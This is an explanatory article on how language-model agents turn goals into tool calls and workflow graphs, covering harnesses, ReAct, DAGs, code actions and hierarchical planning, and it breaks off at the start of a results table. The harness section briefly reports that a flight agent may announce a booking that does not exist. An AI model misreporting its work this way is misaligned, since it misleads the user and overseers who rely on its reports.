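# Agentic workflow generation: how language-model agents turn a goal into tool calls, physical steps and graphs of actions

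## From a request to a set of actions: the background

Agentic workflow generation is the task of turning a goal stated in plain words into actions that a machine can carry out, in an order that works. Language-model agents attempt this task. A large language model on its own takes in text, and often images, and produces text. Gertler, Novelli and Floridi (2026) point out in *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* that such a model does not run a persistent loop and so is not yet an agent. It becomes one when the software around it supplies at least a memory that carries over from one call to the next and tools for acting on something outside the model.

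An employee planning a business trip asks an agent to book a flight to Seoul, book a hotel near COEX (a convention centre in the city) and send the itinerary to the team. The request is adapted from an example in *OrchestrationBench* (Ahn, Lee and colleagues, 2026), a test of how well language models plan and use tools across everyday services. It can be met in five steps: search flights (A), book a flight (B), search hotels (C), book a hotel (D) and share the itinerary (E). The employee mentioned only B, D and E. The agent has to work out that it also needs the two searches, and which steps have to wait for others.

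Computer scientists studied how to order actions long before language models existed. *STRIPS* (Fikes and Nilsson, 1971) described a problem solver that searches for a sequence of operators leading from an initial model of the world to one in which a given goal holds. The Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL) of 1998 became the field's common notation. One PDDL file defines the kinds of object and the possible actions, and a second gives the starting state and the goal (*Which LLM is Best for Translating Natural Language Goals to PDDL*, 2026). Developers of business software faced the same problem in office work. In 1996 the Workflow Management Coalition defined a workflow as the automation of a business process in which documents, information or tasks pass between participants "according to a set of procedural rules" (reprinted in *Workflow An Introduction*). Analysts now draw such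 processes in a standard notation, BPMN. *From Process Models to Composable Agentic Workflows* (2026) connects the two traditions by having the diagram fix how the work progresses while agents carry out activities within it. In both traditions a specialist wrote down the possible actions or drew the process by hand, whereas a language-model agent proposes the actions itself from a plain request and some short tool descriptions.

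### Describing a tool and calling it

A tool is a function, such as a flight search, that a programmer makes available to a model. In OpenAI's guide *Function calling*, a function's definition includes a name, a description of when and how to use the function, and a schema for its arguments. The schema gives each argument a type and can restrict it to a fixed set of values. For instance, the guide's weather function takes a location as free text and a temperature unit that must be celsius or fahrenheit. Anthropic's *Define tools* has the same three fields under slightly different names. The model receives this definition but not the function's code.

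Ahn and colleagues built a catalogue of nearly a hundred virtual tools, including one for each step of the Seoul trip. The tool names below come from the catalogue, but the arguments and results are illustrative.

| Step | Tool | Arguments | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A. Search flights | findFlightInfo | origin, destination, date | list of flights, each with a flight ID |
| B. Book flight | bookFlight | flight ID, passenger | booking reference and times |
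| C. Search hotels | getAccommodationInfo | place, check-in, check-out | list of hotels, each with a hotel ID |
| D. Book hotel | bookAccommodation | hotel ID, dates, guest | booking reference and address |
| E. Share itinerary | sendMessage | recipients, text | confirmation of sending |

A tool call is a structured request to run one of these functions with particular arguments. For step B, the model might produce the name bookFlight, the flight ID "F2" and the employee's name. Each call has an identifier, which is repeated in the result so that results can be matched to calls when several are open at once. The result may be structured data, plain text or an error code. According to Anthropic's *How tool use works*, the model "never runs anything on its own". A program executes the call, either in the developer's application or, for some common tools such as web search, on the model provider's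 servers.

OpenAI offers a strict mode that makes calls conform to the schema. This prevents a booking with no hotel ID, or one with text where a number belongs, but not a correctly formatted booking for the wrong day. A schema also cannot supply information the user left out, such as the city of departure in the Seoul request. For such cases, Ahn and colleagues let the model reply without making a call, either by asking the user for the missing information or by reporting that the request breaks a tool's rules, for example because the return date falls before the departure.

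The table also shows much of the reason tool calls are hard to order. A PDDL action lists its preconditions in a formal language, so a planner can compute what has to come first. A tool definition has no field for preconditions, so the model has to infer that the flight search comes before the booking. It can do so here because bookFlight needs a flight ID and only findFlightInfo returns one.

### The harness

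The harness is the software that gives the model its tool definitions, runs its calls and returns the results, though usage of the term varies. Hugging Face's *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* uses "scaffolding" for the prompt and tool descriptions and "harness" for the loop that calls the model, while Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* treats the two words as synonyms. Gertler and colleagues also use a single term, arguing that the two parts do not stay separate because running systems keep reassembling the prompt and tool list.

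For the Seoul trip, the harness might start by sending the model the request and the tool definitions. The model replies with two calls, one to search for flights and one for hotels, since current interfaces accept several calls in one response. The harness runs both, adds the results to the conversation and sends the whole conversation back to the model. The model picks a flight and a hotel from the results and returns two booking calls. Once both bookings are confirmed, it returns a call to message the team. On the fourth pass, it returns text with no call, and the loop ends. A loop can also stop early if a response hits a length limit or the model refuses to continue.

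Gertler and colleagues divide a harness into eight components, including memory, the tool interface, permissions, checks on the output, and the handling of retries and time limits. In their example of a research agent, searching and reading go ahead automatically, while submitting a form needs the user's approval. Under the same policy, the travel agent would run both searches freely but pause for approval before either purchase. Retrying a failed search does little harm, but retrying a booking whose confirmation was lost may buy a second ticket. Output checks matter because the model's closing message is weak evidence of success. Anthropic notes that a flight agent may announce a booking when no reservation exists in the database.

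A score on agent tasks depends on the harness as well as the model. Gertler and colleagues collect several comparisons in which the model stays the same and the harness changes. GPT-4o solved 21.5% of the hard tasks in CORE-Bench with a harness made for that benchmark and 6.7% with AutoGPT, a general-purpose one. On SWE-Bench Mobile, a set of 50 programming tasks, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 12% in one coding product and 2% in another. That is only six tasks against one, and the comparison did not equalise computing effort. A more controlled test on 169 programming tasks provides better evidence. In that test, a single package of harness changes raised the number of complete solutions from 43 to 72.

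The model and the harness are also less separate than the definition suggests, because developers train models with particular harnesses in mind. Anthropic reports that it optimised Claude on thousands of successful runs with its own published tool schemas, including those for running shell commands and editing files, and that Claude calls these tools more reliably than equivalent ones designed by customers.

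### Thought, action and observation

The loop comes from *ReAct* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022), whose title combines "reasoning" and "acting". Earlier work had mostly treated the two separately. Some researchers prompted models to reason in writing before answering, without access to outside facts, while others had models choose actions without writing down any reasoning. In *ReAct*, the model writes a thought and then an action, the environment returns an observation, and the cycle repeats with all of this text in the model's context.

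Formally, at time *t* the agent has a context *c*ₜ, made up of all its past observations and actions and the latest observation, and chooses an action from a set *A*. ReAct enlarges this set to *A* ∪ *L*, where *L* is the space of language. An element of *L* is called a thought. A thought doesn't affect the environment, so it returns no observation. It only extends the context, so *c*ₜ₊₁ consists of *c*ₜ followed by the thought. In the Seoul trip example, "F2 lands before noon and costs less than F1" is a thought. It doesn't change the airline's records, but the model can read it when filling in the flight ID.

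In their first experiments, Yao and colleagues gave Google's PaLM-540B model three actions on Wikipedia: search for a page, look up a string in it, and finish with an answer. They taught it the format with a few worked examples in the prompt. On HotpotQA, whose questions need facts from more than one passage, ReAct answered 27.4% correctly, compared with 25.7% for acting alone and 29.4% for reasoning alone. On the fact-checking set FEVER, it scored 60.9%, compared with 58.9% for acting alone and 56.3% for reasoning alone. These gains in accuracy were modest, but the kinds of error differed far more. In a sample of failed HotpotQA runs, the researchers attributed 56% of the reasoning-only failures to invented facts or reasoning, and none of ReAct's. ReAct failed instead through faulty reasoning, which included repeating the same thoughts and actions, and through searches that returned nothing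 useful.

The gain was larger in ALFWorld, a text game set in a simulated household. On 134 games not used in the prompts, the best ReAct prompt succeeded in 71% and the best action-only prompt in 45%. Without thoughts, the model tended to lose track of which subgoal it had reached.

Later work disputes the explanation. *On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models* (2024) reports that the gains in tasks such as ALFWorld came from how closely the worked examples resembled the task, and that small changes to the examples, even swapping in synonyms, could hurt performance. This is a serious objection to the claim that interleaved thoughts make a model a better planner. It matters much less to the use of the loop for running tools, because developers now train models on the format directly instead of relying on a few examples in a prompt to teach it. Thoughts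 also remain part of the loop. For its reasoning models, OpenAI requires developers to send the model's reasoning items back along with the tool results.

### When the action is a robot skill or a piece of reasoning

Actions can also be physical skills, such as a robot picking up a cup or driving to a table. Whether a skill can succeed depends on the scene in front of the robot. Yao and colleagues describe two robot systems from 2022 that dealt with this. In SayCan, a language model proposed actions, and a second model re-ranked them by feasibility, based on what the robot could see. Inner Monologue added feedback from the environment so that the language model could respond to what had happened.

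The scene also limits how much anyone can plan in advance. An ALFWorld agent that has to examine a paper under a desk lamp may need to check one desk after another to find the lamp, in a house with more than 50 locations. Nobody can list those moves from the opening description alone. Qiao, Fang and colleagues (2024) describe this problem in *Benchmarking Agentic Workflow Generation*, which introduces WorFBench, a collection of tasks with reference workflows. They could match one step to each call in function-calling tasks, but embodied tasks, which a robot or simulated body carries out, needed coarser steps that someone could state from the task and the initial surroundings.

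A reasoning operation, by contrast, takes place entirely inside the model. Adding up the cost of the trip or comparing two hotels can be a separate step, executed by the same language model, and WorFBench includes mathematical and common-sense problems whose steps are largely of this kind. *From Static Templates to Dynamic Runtime Graphs* (Yue, Bhandari and colleagues, 2026) also includes model calls and validation among the possible steps of a workflow, alongside retrieval and tool use. Such a step differs from a thought in ReAct because another step in the workflow depends on its output. A failed booking usually returns an error, but a wrong total does not, so it goes into the message to the team unless a later step checks it.

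### The trip as a graph

Since tool calls, robot skills and reasoning operations can all be steps, researchers need a notation that does not depend on the kind of action, and most of them use graphs. A graph consists of nodes, which here stand for steps, and edges, which are arrows between them. An arrow from A to B means that A has to finish before B starts. The Seoul trip has five nodes and four edges:

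```
A search flights  →  B book flight  ─┐
                                     ├→  E share itinerary
C search hotels   →  D book hotel   ─┘
```

Ahn and colleagues divide the trip into three larger units: book the flight, find and book the hotel, and share the itinerary. The third unit lists the first two as prerequisites. Splitting each booking into a search and a purchase shows the arrows A→B and C→D, which their version hides inside the booking units.

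A graph like this is a directed acyclic graph, or DAG. "Directed" means that the edges have a direction, and "acyclic" means that no path along the arrows leads back to its starting point. A valid order, or topological order, lists all the nodes so that every arrow points from an earlier node to a later one. One way to find such an order is to pick any node with no incoming arrows, write it down, erase it and its outgoing arrows, and repeat until no nodes are left. In the trip example, the first pick can be A or C. E always comes last, because its two incoming arrows are erased only when B and D are.

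Five steps can be arranged in 120 orders, six of which are valid here: ABCDE, ACBDE, ACDBE, CABDE, CADBE and CDABE. An agent that books the flight before looking at hotels and one that starts with the hotel may both be right. A numbered list shows only one order, so someone who reads "A, B, C, D, E" cannot tell whether the hotel search has to wait for the flight booking or just happens to come after it. The graph has no path from B to C, which means the hotel search does not have to wait.

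If the procedure reaches a point where every remaining node has an incoming arrow, the graph contains a cycle and has no valid order. Suppose the team insists on approving the itinerary before anyone buys the flight. That adds an arrow from E to B, but there is already one from B to E, so each step would have to come before the other. The agent can remove the cycle by splitting E into a draft itinerary, sent for approval before the purchase, and a final one, sent after both bookings.

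## What a workflow is, and how it differs from a plan, a program and a record

The graph of the Seoul trip is a workflow: a set of steps for reaching a goal, together with the dependencies between them. Qiao and colleagues needed an exact version of this idea for WorFBench. They write the generation of a workflow as

G(V, E) ← M_θ(q, A)

Here *q* is the task in plain words, and *A* is the list of available actions, which can mix functions, tools and robot skills. M_θ is the language model with trained parameters θ. The output *G* is a directed acyclic graph with a set of nodes *V* and a set of edges *E*. Each node vᵢ is a short text describing a subtask, and each edge (vᵢ, vⱼ) is an arrow from vᵢ to vⱼ. The task counts as complete only once every node has run in an order consistent with *E*.

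Language models write text from left to right, and a graph is awkward to produce that way. Qiao and colleagues therefore add an intermediate stage:

G(V, E) ← C(V) ← M_θ(q, A)

C(V) is the node chain, a numbered list of the nodes in one valid order. The model writes the list first and then the arrows, as pairs of numbers. For the Seoul trip, with START and END marking the two ends of the graph, the output could be:

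```
chain:  1 search flights   2 search hotels   3 book flight
        4 book hotel       5 share itinerary
edges:  (START,1) (START,2) (1,3) (2,4) (3,5) (4,5) (5,END)
```

GPT-4 drafted the reference workflows. To check that each chain was a valid order of its graph, Qiao and colleagues sorted the graph, always taking the lowest-numbered node available, and discarded the example if the result differed from the chain. This removed 29.77% of the data. The check catches arrows that point backwards, but not missing arrows or unnecessary ones that point forwards. The researchers also checked the test set by hand.

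The right-hand side of the definition contains only *q* and *A*, so the model writes *G* without any tool results, and the output is a plan. It is looser than a *STRIPS* operator sequence because it does not fix the order of independent steps. It is not yet a program, because "book flight" contains no flight ID and something still has to turn it into a call. A record exists only once the steps run. Writers on agents use "workflow" for all of these, which makes their claims hard to compare.

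### Template, realised graph and trace

Yue and colleagues deal with the ambiguity by defining three objects. The first is a template, the reusable design that exists before any particular request arrives. They write it as (V, E, Φ, Σ, A). *V* and *E* are nodes and edges as before. Φ contains each node's settings, such as its prompt, model or tool schema, and Σ is the policy that decides which node runs next. *A* is the set of permitted changes, such as switching on an optional node, rather than the action list it stands for in WorFBench.

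The second object is the realised graph, the structure that the system uses for one request. The third is the trace, a list of entries (sₜ, aₜ, oₜ, cₜ) for the moments *t* = 1 to *T* of the run. Each entry contains the state of the system, the action, the observation and the cost in tokens, time or money.

Suppose a company keeps one travel template with the five steps of the Seoul trip and an optional visa check. For an employee who needs no visa, the realised graph has only the five steps. The trace might show that the first hotel search timed out and the second returned eight hotels. Neither event appears in the template, and the timeout is weak evidence of the template's quality.

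Yue and colleagues build this point into the objective that a designer tries to maximise. Each run is scored as R(τ; x) − λC(τ), where τ is the trace, *x* the request, *R* the quality of the result, *C* the cost and λ the weight given to cost. The designer tries to maximise the average score over requests, the graphs that the system might use for each request, and the traces that each graph might produce. One failed run is therefore not enough to tell whether the graph was bad or a good graph failed because a tool was broken.

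The survey then classifies systems by when they set the structure and how much of it can change for a single request. The Seoul column below is illustrative.

| When the structure is settled | What can change per request | Seoul trip |
|---|---|---|
| Offline, before deployment | Nothing | Every trip uses the same tested template |
| Before execution | Selection from a larger graph | The system leaves out the visa check |
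| Before execution | Generation of a new graph | The model writes a graph for this trip |
| During execution | Editing of the graph | Flights sell out, so the model adds a train search |

AFlow belongs in the first row because it runs and scores many candidate graphs, then keeps a good one for later use. AgentConductor belongs in the last row, since it executes a graph, uses the errors and costs to write a new one for the same problem, and repeats this until it succeeds or exhausts its budget. Selection is the most limited way of adapting to a request, because a system can only switch on steps that are already in the larger graph.

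Under Yue and colleagues' distinction between static and dynamic, a template that contains the rule "if retrieval fails, retry once" is static, even though its runs differ, because its author wrote the rule in advance. A model that writes a new graph for each request is still dynamic if developers trained it offline, because the graph doesn't exist until the request arrives.

### What a directed acyclic graph can express

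Qiao and colleagues note that their workflows have the same expressive power as marked graphs, a restricted class of Petri nets. A Petri net has transitions and places, which hold tokens. A transition can fire when every place leading into it holds a token. It then takes one token from each of those places and puts one in each place it leads to. The Seoul trip becomes a Petri net if each step is a transition and each arrow is a place. Booking the flight puts a token on the arrow from B to E, booking the hotel puts one on the arrow from D to E, and the message goes out once both tokens have arrived.

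In a marked graph, every place has exactly one transition leading in and one leading out. Several transitions can be ready at once, so work can run in parallel. A Petri net represents a choice as two transitions that could use the same token, which cannot happen in a marked graph. Marked graphs can contain cycles, and so can repeat transitions, but WorFBench's graphs match only the acyclic ones, which have neither choice nor repetition.

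Both limits show up in ordinary requests, such as "book the cheaper of two flights". If the graph has one node for booking F1 and another for booking F2, the employee ends up with two tickets, because the task is complete only when every node has run. The model can avoid this by moving the choice inside a step. It searches, compares the prices and books whichever flight ID the comparison returns, so the graph has the same shape whichever flight is cheaper.

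That solution works because the alternatives differ only in an argument. It fails if they require different steps. For example, if the cheaper flight returns the same evening, the employee needs no hotel, so steps C and D should be skipped. But a graph in which every node has to run can't skip steps conditionally.

A request to keep checking until a seat is free raises the other problem, since an arrow from the check back to itself is a cycle. Badmus and Pandey (2026), in *PowerDAG*, an agent system for analysing electricity distribution grids, point out that the ban on cycles applies to individual calls, so an agent can still use the same tool repeatedly. Three searches become three nodes in a row. But whoever draws the graph in advance has to guess the number of checks. With three nodes, the agent stops too soon if a seat opens at the fourth check, and makes two unnecessary checks if a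 seat is free at the first. An acyclic graph can record the loop exactly after the run, when the number of checks is known, but it can't plan the loop beforehand.

The model could also write a single node, "wait for a free seat", and leave the repetition to the executor. The graph is then acyclic again, but it no longer shows how often the system checks or when it gives up.

### Branches and loops on visual platforms

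Companies that build workflows by hand often use platforms such as Dify and Coze, where the user connects boxes on a canvas. *Chat2Workflow* (Zhong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models can generate working workflows for these platforms from a conversation. It keeps the G(V, E) notation but writes an edge as (vᵢ, p, vⱼ), where *p* is the index of the output port through which execution leaves vᵢ. An ordinary node has one output port, and a branching node has several.

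On Dify, an If-Else node checks its conditions in order and follows the path of the first one that holds, or the ELSE path if none does. For the same-evening flight, port 0 could lead straight to the message and port 1 to the hotel search. A node now runs only if execution reaches it, so the rule that every node has to run no longer applies. Incoming arrows also change meaning. Step E has one arrow from the branch without a hotel and one from the hotel booking, and if it waited for both, as it would in WorFBench, it would wait forever. The platform therefore needs a way to merge alternative branches. The Variable Aggregator, one of the twenty node types in Chat2Workflow, does this.

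The platforms handle repetition by placing one workflow inside another. An Iteration node contains a smaller workflow and applies it to each item in a list, for instance to find a hotel room for each of six colleagues. The Iteration node counts as a single node in the outer graph, which stays acyclic. Models can wrongly represent this containment as a dependency. In one example from Zhong and colleagues, Kimi-K2-Instruct drew an arrow from an Iteration node to the first node inside it, and the platform could not run the workflow.

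Iteration treats the items independently, but in Dify's *Loop* each pass can build on the one before. The author defines variables that persist from pass to pass, a condition for stopping, and a maximum number of passes in case the condition is never met. The seat check would stop when the number of free seats rises above zero, or after 20 passes.

n8n, another automation platform, has a more literal method. The user connects a node's output to the input of an earlier node and adds an IF node that decides when to stop. This drawing contains a cycle, and yet the workflow runs without trouble. A cycle is fatal in WorFBench's notation because an arrow there can only mean "wait for this step to finish". On n8n, the arrow back to an earlier node means "go there and run it again".

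### Code as a workflow

Programming languages already have branches and loops, so a model that writes code can use both without any special nodes. *Executable Code Actions Elicit Better LLM Agents* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) proposed CodeAct, in which each of the agent's actions is a piece of Python. Agents at the time mostly wrote each action as text or as JSON, a format for structured data, and made one call per action. Developers had to define an extra tool to imitate an if-statement. In CodeAct, a single action can pass the output of one tool to another or run the same tools over a whole list.

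Wang and colleagues ran two experiments with 17 models. The first tested single calls, where loops and branches cannot help, and code matched or beat text and JSON for most models. The second used 82 new tasks that typically need several calls to several tools. The best model, a GPT-4 version from late 2023, solved 61 tasks with code, 44 with text and 43 with JSON. It averaged 5.5 turns with code and more than 7.5 with either text or JSON. The advantage of code was clearest on the tasks that combine tools, so it probably came more from control flow than from familiarity with Python. On those tasks, code came first or tied for first for 12 of the 17 models, but one of the 12 scored zero in all three formats, and Claude Instant did better with JSON.

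Anthropic and OpenAI now both sell a feature that lets a model call tools from code it writes. In Anthropic's *Programmatic tool calling*, the model writes Python that runs in an isolated container. When the code reaches a tool call, it pauses, the developer's application runs the tool, and the result goes back to the code without passing through the model. OpenAI's *Programmatic Tool Calling* works similarly with JavaScript.

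The following script handles the Seoul trip, including both difficult requests. It uses the same tool names as before, but the arguments, result fields and wait function are illustrative.

```python
for check in range(20):
    flights = await findFlightInfo(origin, "Seoul", date)
    free = [f for f in flights if f["seats"] > 0]
    if free:
        break
    await wait(minutes=30)
else:
    raise RuntimeError("No seat after 20 checks")

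cheapest = min(free, key=lambda f: f["price"])
flight = await bookFlight(cheapest["id"], passenger)

if cheapest["overnight"]:
    hotels = await getAccommodationInfo("COEX", date, next_day)
    hotel = await bookAccommodation(hotels[0]["id"], date, next_day, passenger)
else:
    hotel = "no hotel needed"

await sendMessage(team, f"Flight: {flight}. Hotel: {hotel}.")
```

The first block searches up to 20 times and stops as soon as it finds a seat. Python runs the `else` after the loop only if no seat was found. The later `if` is the branch that the acyclic graph could not express. If the tools work, the script can run in 41 ways. It can find a seat on any of the 20 checks, with or without a hotel afterwards, or it can find no seat. One template thus gives 41 possible realised graphs, all acyclic.

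The script contains no list of arrows. Yue and colleagues describe the graph in such cases as implicit in the control flow. A reader can recover the dependencies by following the variables. `bookFlight` needs `cheapest`, which comes from `free`, which comes from the search. The order of the lines also adds constraints that are not dependencies. The hotel search waits for the flight booking only because it comes later in the script. Calls overlap only if the script explicitly starts them together, as `Promise.all` does in OpenAI's JavaScript.

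Some choices also cannot be written as code. The script books the first hotel in the list, but the model would have to judge which hotel suits the employee. OpenAI recommends programs for work with predictable control flow. It recommends direct calls where each result needs fresh judgment and, by default, for actions that change something or need approval. On that advice, a script would search for flights, and the model would make the two purchases through direct calls. The measured benefits of programs also depend on the kind of work. Anthropic reports that they cut billed input tokens by about 38%, with no change in accuracy, on a project-management test with 75 tools. On τ²-bench, a customer-service test where each turn needs only one or two calls in sequence, scores stayed the same and costs rose by about 8%.

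The same idea applies when each step is a whole agent. In Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, the model can write a JavaScript file that starts and coordinates other agents, tens to hundreds in one session according to Anthropic's *Introducing dynamic workflows in Claude Code*. The function `agent()` starts one agent, `pipeline()` runs one for each item in a list, and `parallel()` runs several at once and waits for them all. By default, Claude Code plans and executes within a single context window, an approach that can break down on long tasks, according to Anthropic's *A harness for every task*. A script instead keeps intermediate results in its variables.

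In its documentation, Anthropic describes the difference between these scripts and ordinary delegation as a matter of "who holds the plan". In ordinary delegation, the model decides turn by turn which agent to start next. The user can read a script before approving the run, save it as a command and run it again with new input. In the survey's terms, a script that the model wrote for one request is a graph generated before execution, and it becomes a static template once the user saves it.

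When a workflow's graph is left implicit, restarting an interrupted run can repeat finished work unnecessarily. Suppose a script starts agents A, B, C and D in that order and B fails. On a relaunch, Claude Code reuses A's result but runs B, C and D again, because it goes by the order in which the agents started. It does this even if C and D had finished and needed nothing from B. With an explicit list of dependencies, a system could rerun only B and the steps that depend on it.

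### Does an agent that only picks its next action generate a workflow?

Many agents run the ReAct loop, choosing one call at a time, and write neither a graph nor a script. Such an agent may book the Seoul trip perfectly, but it is unclear whether it has generated a workflow.

One reason to say that an agent's run produces a workflow is that the finished run has steps and dependencies. Yue and colleagues hold that every executed workflow has a realised graph, and they intend their framework to cover autonomous agents as well as fixed pipelines. Researchers also take workflows from such runs. Qiao and colleagues derived many of their reference workflows from recorded runs in the thought-action-observation format, and Badmus and Pandey give their grid agent an archive of verified call sequences to imitate. If the graph of a good run can serve as the right answer in a benchmark or as a model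 for later work, it seems odd to deny that the run produced a workflow.

But a trace, like a numbered list, does not contain the arrows. The order A, B, C, D, E has ten pairs of steps, and each pair may or may not have an arrow from the earlier step to the later one, so 1,024 sets of arrows are compatible with it. The data narrows this down, since the flight ID in the booking visibly came from the search. Other dependencies don't show in the data, so whoever turns a trace into a graph has to supply knowledge that the trace lacks. Badmus and Pandey describe a power-flow solver that runs before the agent has updated the network model. The solver reports success but returns results for the wrong state. Nothing passes directly from the update to the solver, so an observer who has only the calls and their outputs could easily miss the arrow between them.

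The argument from the trace also includes too many agents. An agent that tries one tool after another and books a hotel by luck leaves a trace too. If leaving a trace were enough, every agent that acts would generate workflows, and "generates workflows" would mean no more than "acts".

The case for no starts from the formal definition, where the model produces *G* from *q* and *A* alone. Badmus and Pandey write the choice of a step-by-step agent quite differently, as

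a_k ∼ π_θ(· | q, W, H_k, Σ)

At step *k*, the model π_θ samples a single call given the request *q*, some retrieved examples *W*, the tool descriptions Σ and the history *H_k* of its actions and observations so far. There is no structure to inspect until the run ends, so the employee cannot notice that the hotel is missing before the agent buys the flight, and the harness cannot identify which later steps could run at the same time.

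Two kinds of agent complicate this answer. Some write a rough plan in a thought before they act, such as "first the flights, then the hotel, then the message", and a user who sees it can object to it. Others rely on structure outside the model. PowerDAG's agent picks one call at a time, but a separate program checks each proposed call against a library of prerequisites. If a prerequisite is missing, the program blocks the call and tells the agent what to do first. Engineers can inspect the prerequisites in advance, but not the sequence of calls the agent will choose. With GPT-5.5, the system completed 98.0% of 150 test queries.

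The survey's rule about branches and loops suggests an answer. A loop written in advance belongs to a static template, however much its runs differ. This includes the harness's loop, which its developer wrote before any run. If we count "call the model" and "run the tool" as the steps, the agent has followed a workflow that someone else designed. If we count the particular searches and bookings as the steps, it has produced a realised graph one node at a time. In either case, the agent did not write down the dependencies between steps before those steps ran.

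Such an agent's run can therefore be said to have a workflow, even though the agent did not generate one. Generating a workflow in the stricter sense requires producing a representation, such as a graph, a script or a list in a thought, early enough for someone to check or change it. The representation can leave some details open, as the script above does with the number of flight searches. Only experiments can establish whether agents that write such a representation do better at their tasks.

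## How finely a task has to be divided

A model that writes a workflow in advance has to stop dividing the task at some point. Qiao and colleagues use a rule of minimum executable granularity, under which each node in WorFBench should be the smallest executable unit that an agent can derive from the task description and the action list. Five volunteers checked the test set for nodes that broke this rule. A node is too large if it combines subtasks, and too small if it contains information the model could not have obtained from the task or the action list. When searching and booking are separate tools, "find and book a flight" is too large a node for the Seoul trip. "Book flight F2" is too small before anyone has searched, because the flight's ID appears only in the search results.

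### The same request for different executors

How finely a task has to be divided depends on what executes each step. Ahn and colleagues have a main model divide each request among specialist models, though it has only a short description of each. The main model treats "Book a flight to Seoul for tomorrow" as one step and assigns it to a travel specialist, which needs at least two calls to complete it, a search and a booking.

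An agent that operates a web browser may have no booking function, so it has to click, type and scroll instead. Jiang, Xi and colleagues (2026), in *Web Agents Should Use Typed Actions Instead of Click-Based Browsing*, contrast searching an airline for flights with clicking once to open the date picker. They estimate that booking travel can take tens of such interactions, and that tasks across several sites can easily exceed a hundred. The flight-booking page in *FP-Agent* (2026), a study of how to recognise browsing agents, helps illustrate why, with its text fields, date pickers, radio buttons, drop-down menus and toggles.

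Some bookings are much shorter. The shortest route from searching for accommodation to checking out on a test site in *Where Did It Go Wrong?* (2026) takes seven steps. *WebPageBench* (2026) also divides buying a rail ticket into seven events, from choosing the departure city to paying, though a single event such as choosing a date can take several clicks. Tasks on live websites can take more steps. *WebFovea* (2026), a browsing agent, solved at most one of eight tasks with a limit of 40 steps and four with a limit of 80. Two of those four needed more than 40 steps.

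The count also varies between models on the same site. In *Designing Agent-Ready Websites for AI Web Agents* (2026), GPT-4.1 averaged about 6 steps per task and Gemini 2.5 Flash about 15. A redesign that made the site easier for machines to read cut the average over three models from 9.31 steps to 6.49. These figures count every step a model took, including detours, rather than the fewest it needed.

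### Matching a step to an action

A step in plain words is executable only if some available action can carry it out. Finding that action is called grounding the step. In one method, retrieval, an encoder turns the text of the step and the description of each tool into vectors, and the program picks the tool whose vector is closest in direction to the step's. Qiao and colleagues used retrieval to check their function-calling data. If the text of a step retrieved a different function from the one in the reference solution, they discarded the whole task, which removed 15.36% of the data. The wording of the remaining steps therefore leads to the right tool, and grounding may be harder for steps that a model words freely.

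Qiao and colleagues also used retrieval to run workflows. A small model, Qwen-2-7B, reasoned about each node in turn, received the function closest to the node's text, and generated a call to it. Its function calls were more accurate than those of several baselines, including GPT-4 with one worked example.

A tool can closely match the wording of a request and still be unusable. "Book a flight" is closest to bookFlight, but an agent can't call bookFlight without a flight ID. Jiang and colleagues argue that retrieval from very large tool libraries should also depend on input and output types, the current site and each tool's preconditions.

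When no tool fits a step, a search for the nearest tool still returns one unless the developer sets a minimum similarity. If the employee needs a visa and the catalogue has no visa tool, the search might return planTravel. The agent could instead divide the step further, use a more general action or tell the user that it cannot help. Jiang and colleagues propose high-level website functions that report a structured failure when they cannot handle a situation. The agent can then replan, choose another function or fall back on clicking.

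Many models are poor at recognizing when not to call a tool. Ahn and colleagues tested whether models withhold a call when information is missing or a tool's rules forbid the request. They scored these rejections with F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of a model's rejections that were correct with the share of necessary rejections it made. On the English data, Qwen3-235B-A22B scored highest, at 0.74, while GPT-4o scored 0.38 and the Korean model kanana-1.5-32.5b scored 0. Kanana still made the right decision in 77% of cases, because most requests did require a tool call.

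### Hierarchical task networks

Researchers in automated planning have long divided tasks using hierarchical task networks (HTNs), an approach that *An Overview of Hierarchical Task Network Planning* (Georgievski and Aiello, 2014) traces to NOAH, a planner from 1975. An HTN contains primitive and compound tasks. The planner can execute a primitive task directly, through an operator with preconditions and effects. It has to break up a compound task using a method, a pair (*c*, *tn*) where *c* is the compound task and *tn* is the network of smaller tasks that replaces it, including constraints such as their order.

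The planner starts with the whole request, picks a compound task, replaces it using a suitable method, and repeats until only primitive tasks remain. For the Seoul trip, this could go as follows:

```
1  [arrange trip]
2  [get to Seoul] [stay near COEX] [share itinerary]
3  search flights, book flight, [stay near COEX], [share itinerary]
4  search flights, book flight, search hotels, book hotel, [share itinerary]
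5  search flights, book flight, search hotels, book hotel, send message
```

Square brackets mark compound tasks. A task can have several methods, and the planner chooses among them by their preconditions, as *Hierarchical Task Network planning in the Goal Lifecycle* (2026) explains. "Get to Seoul" might have one method for flying and another for taking the train, which applies only if the employee starts in South Korea. The plan must also be executable from the initial state, so each operator's preconditions must hold when the plan reaches it.

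In an HTN, a specialist decides in advance which tasks are primitive and writes every method by hand. This takes substantial time, according to *A Review of Symbolic, Subsymbolic and Hybrid Methods for Sequential Decision Making* (2023), and mistakes carry over into the plans. Georgievski and Aiello report that the organisers of the 2000 International Planning Competition disqualified the HTN planner SHOP because errors in its domain knowledge led it to produce plans that did not solve the problems. Researchers then argued over whether giving a planner so much knowledge was cheating. A language model can propose subtasks without a hand-written library of methods, but completing them is not guaranteed to complete the original task.

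### Dividing only after a failure

Prasad, Koller and colleagues (2023), in *ADaPT*, used a language model in this way and also stopped fixing the size of a step in advance. Their system first tries to carry out the whole task and divides it only if the attempt fails. It has an executor, which runs a ReAct loop, and a planner, which proposes a short list of subtasks, typically three to five. A fixed program connects them:

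```
adapt(task, depth):
    if the executor reports success: return success
    if depth = maximum depth: return failure
    ask the planner for subtasks and an operator
    AND: call adapt(subtask, depth + 1) on each in order; all must succeed
    OR:  call adapt(subtask, depth + 1) on each until one succeeds
```

In one household task, the agent has to put a clean mug on a desk. If the executor fails at the whole task, the planner divides it into steps joined by AND, such as finding a mug, cleaning it and putting it on the desk. If the executor then fails to find a mug, the planner divides only that step, into looking on the countertop OR looking in the cabinet. With OR, the agent skips the cabinet if it finds a mug on the countertop, a kind of choice that WorFBench's graphs cannot express.

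Prasad and colleagues tested ADaPT with GPT-3.5 in ALFWorld, in the simulated online shop WebShop, and in TextCraft, a text game they built about crafting Minecraft items. The table gives success rates as percentages.

| Method | ALFWorld | WebShop | TextCraft |
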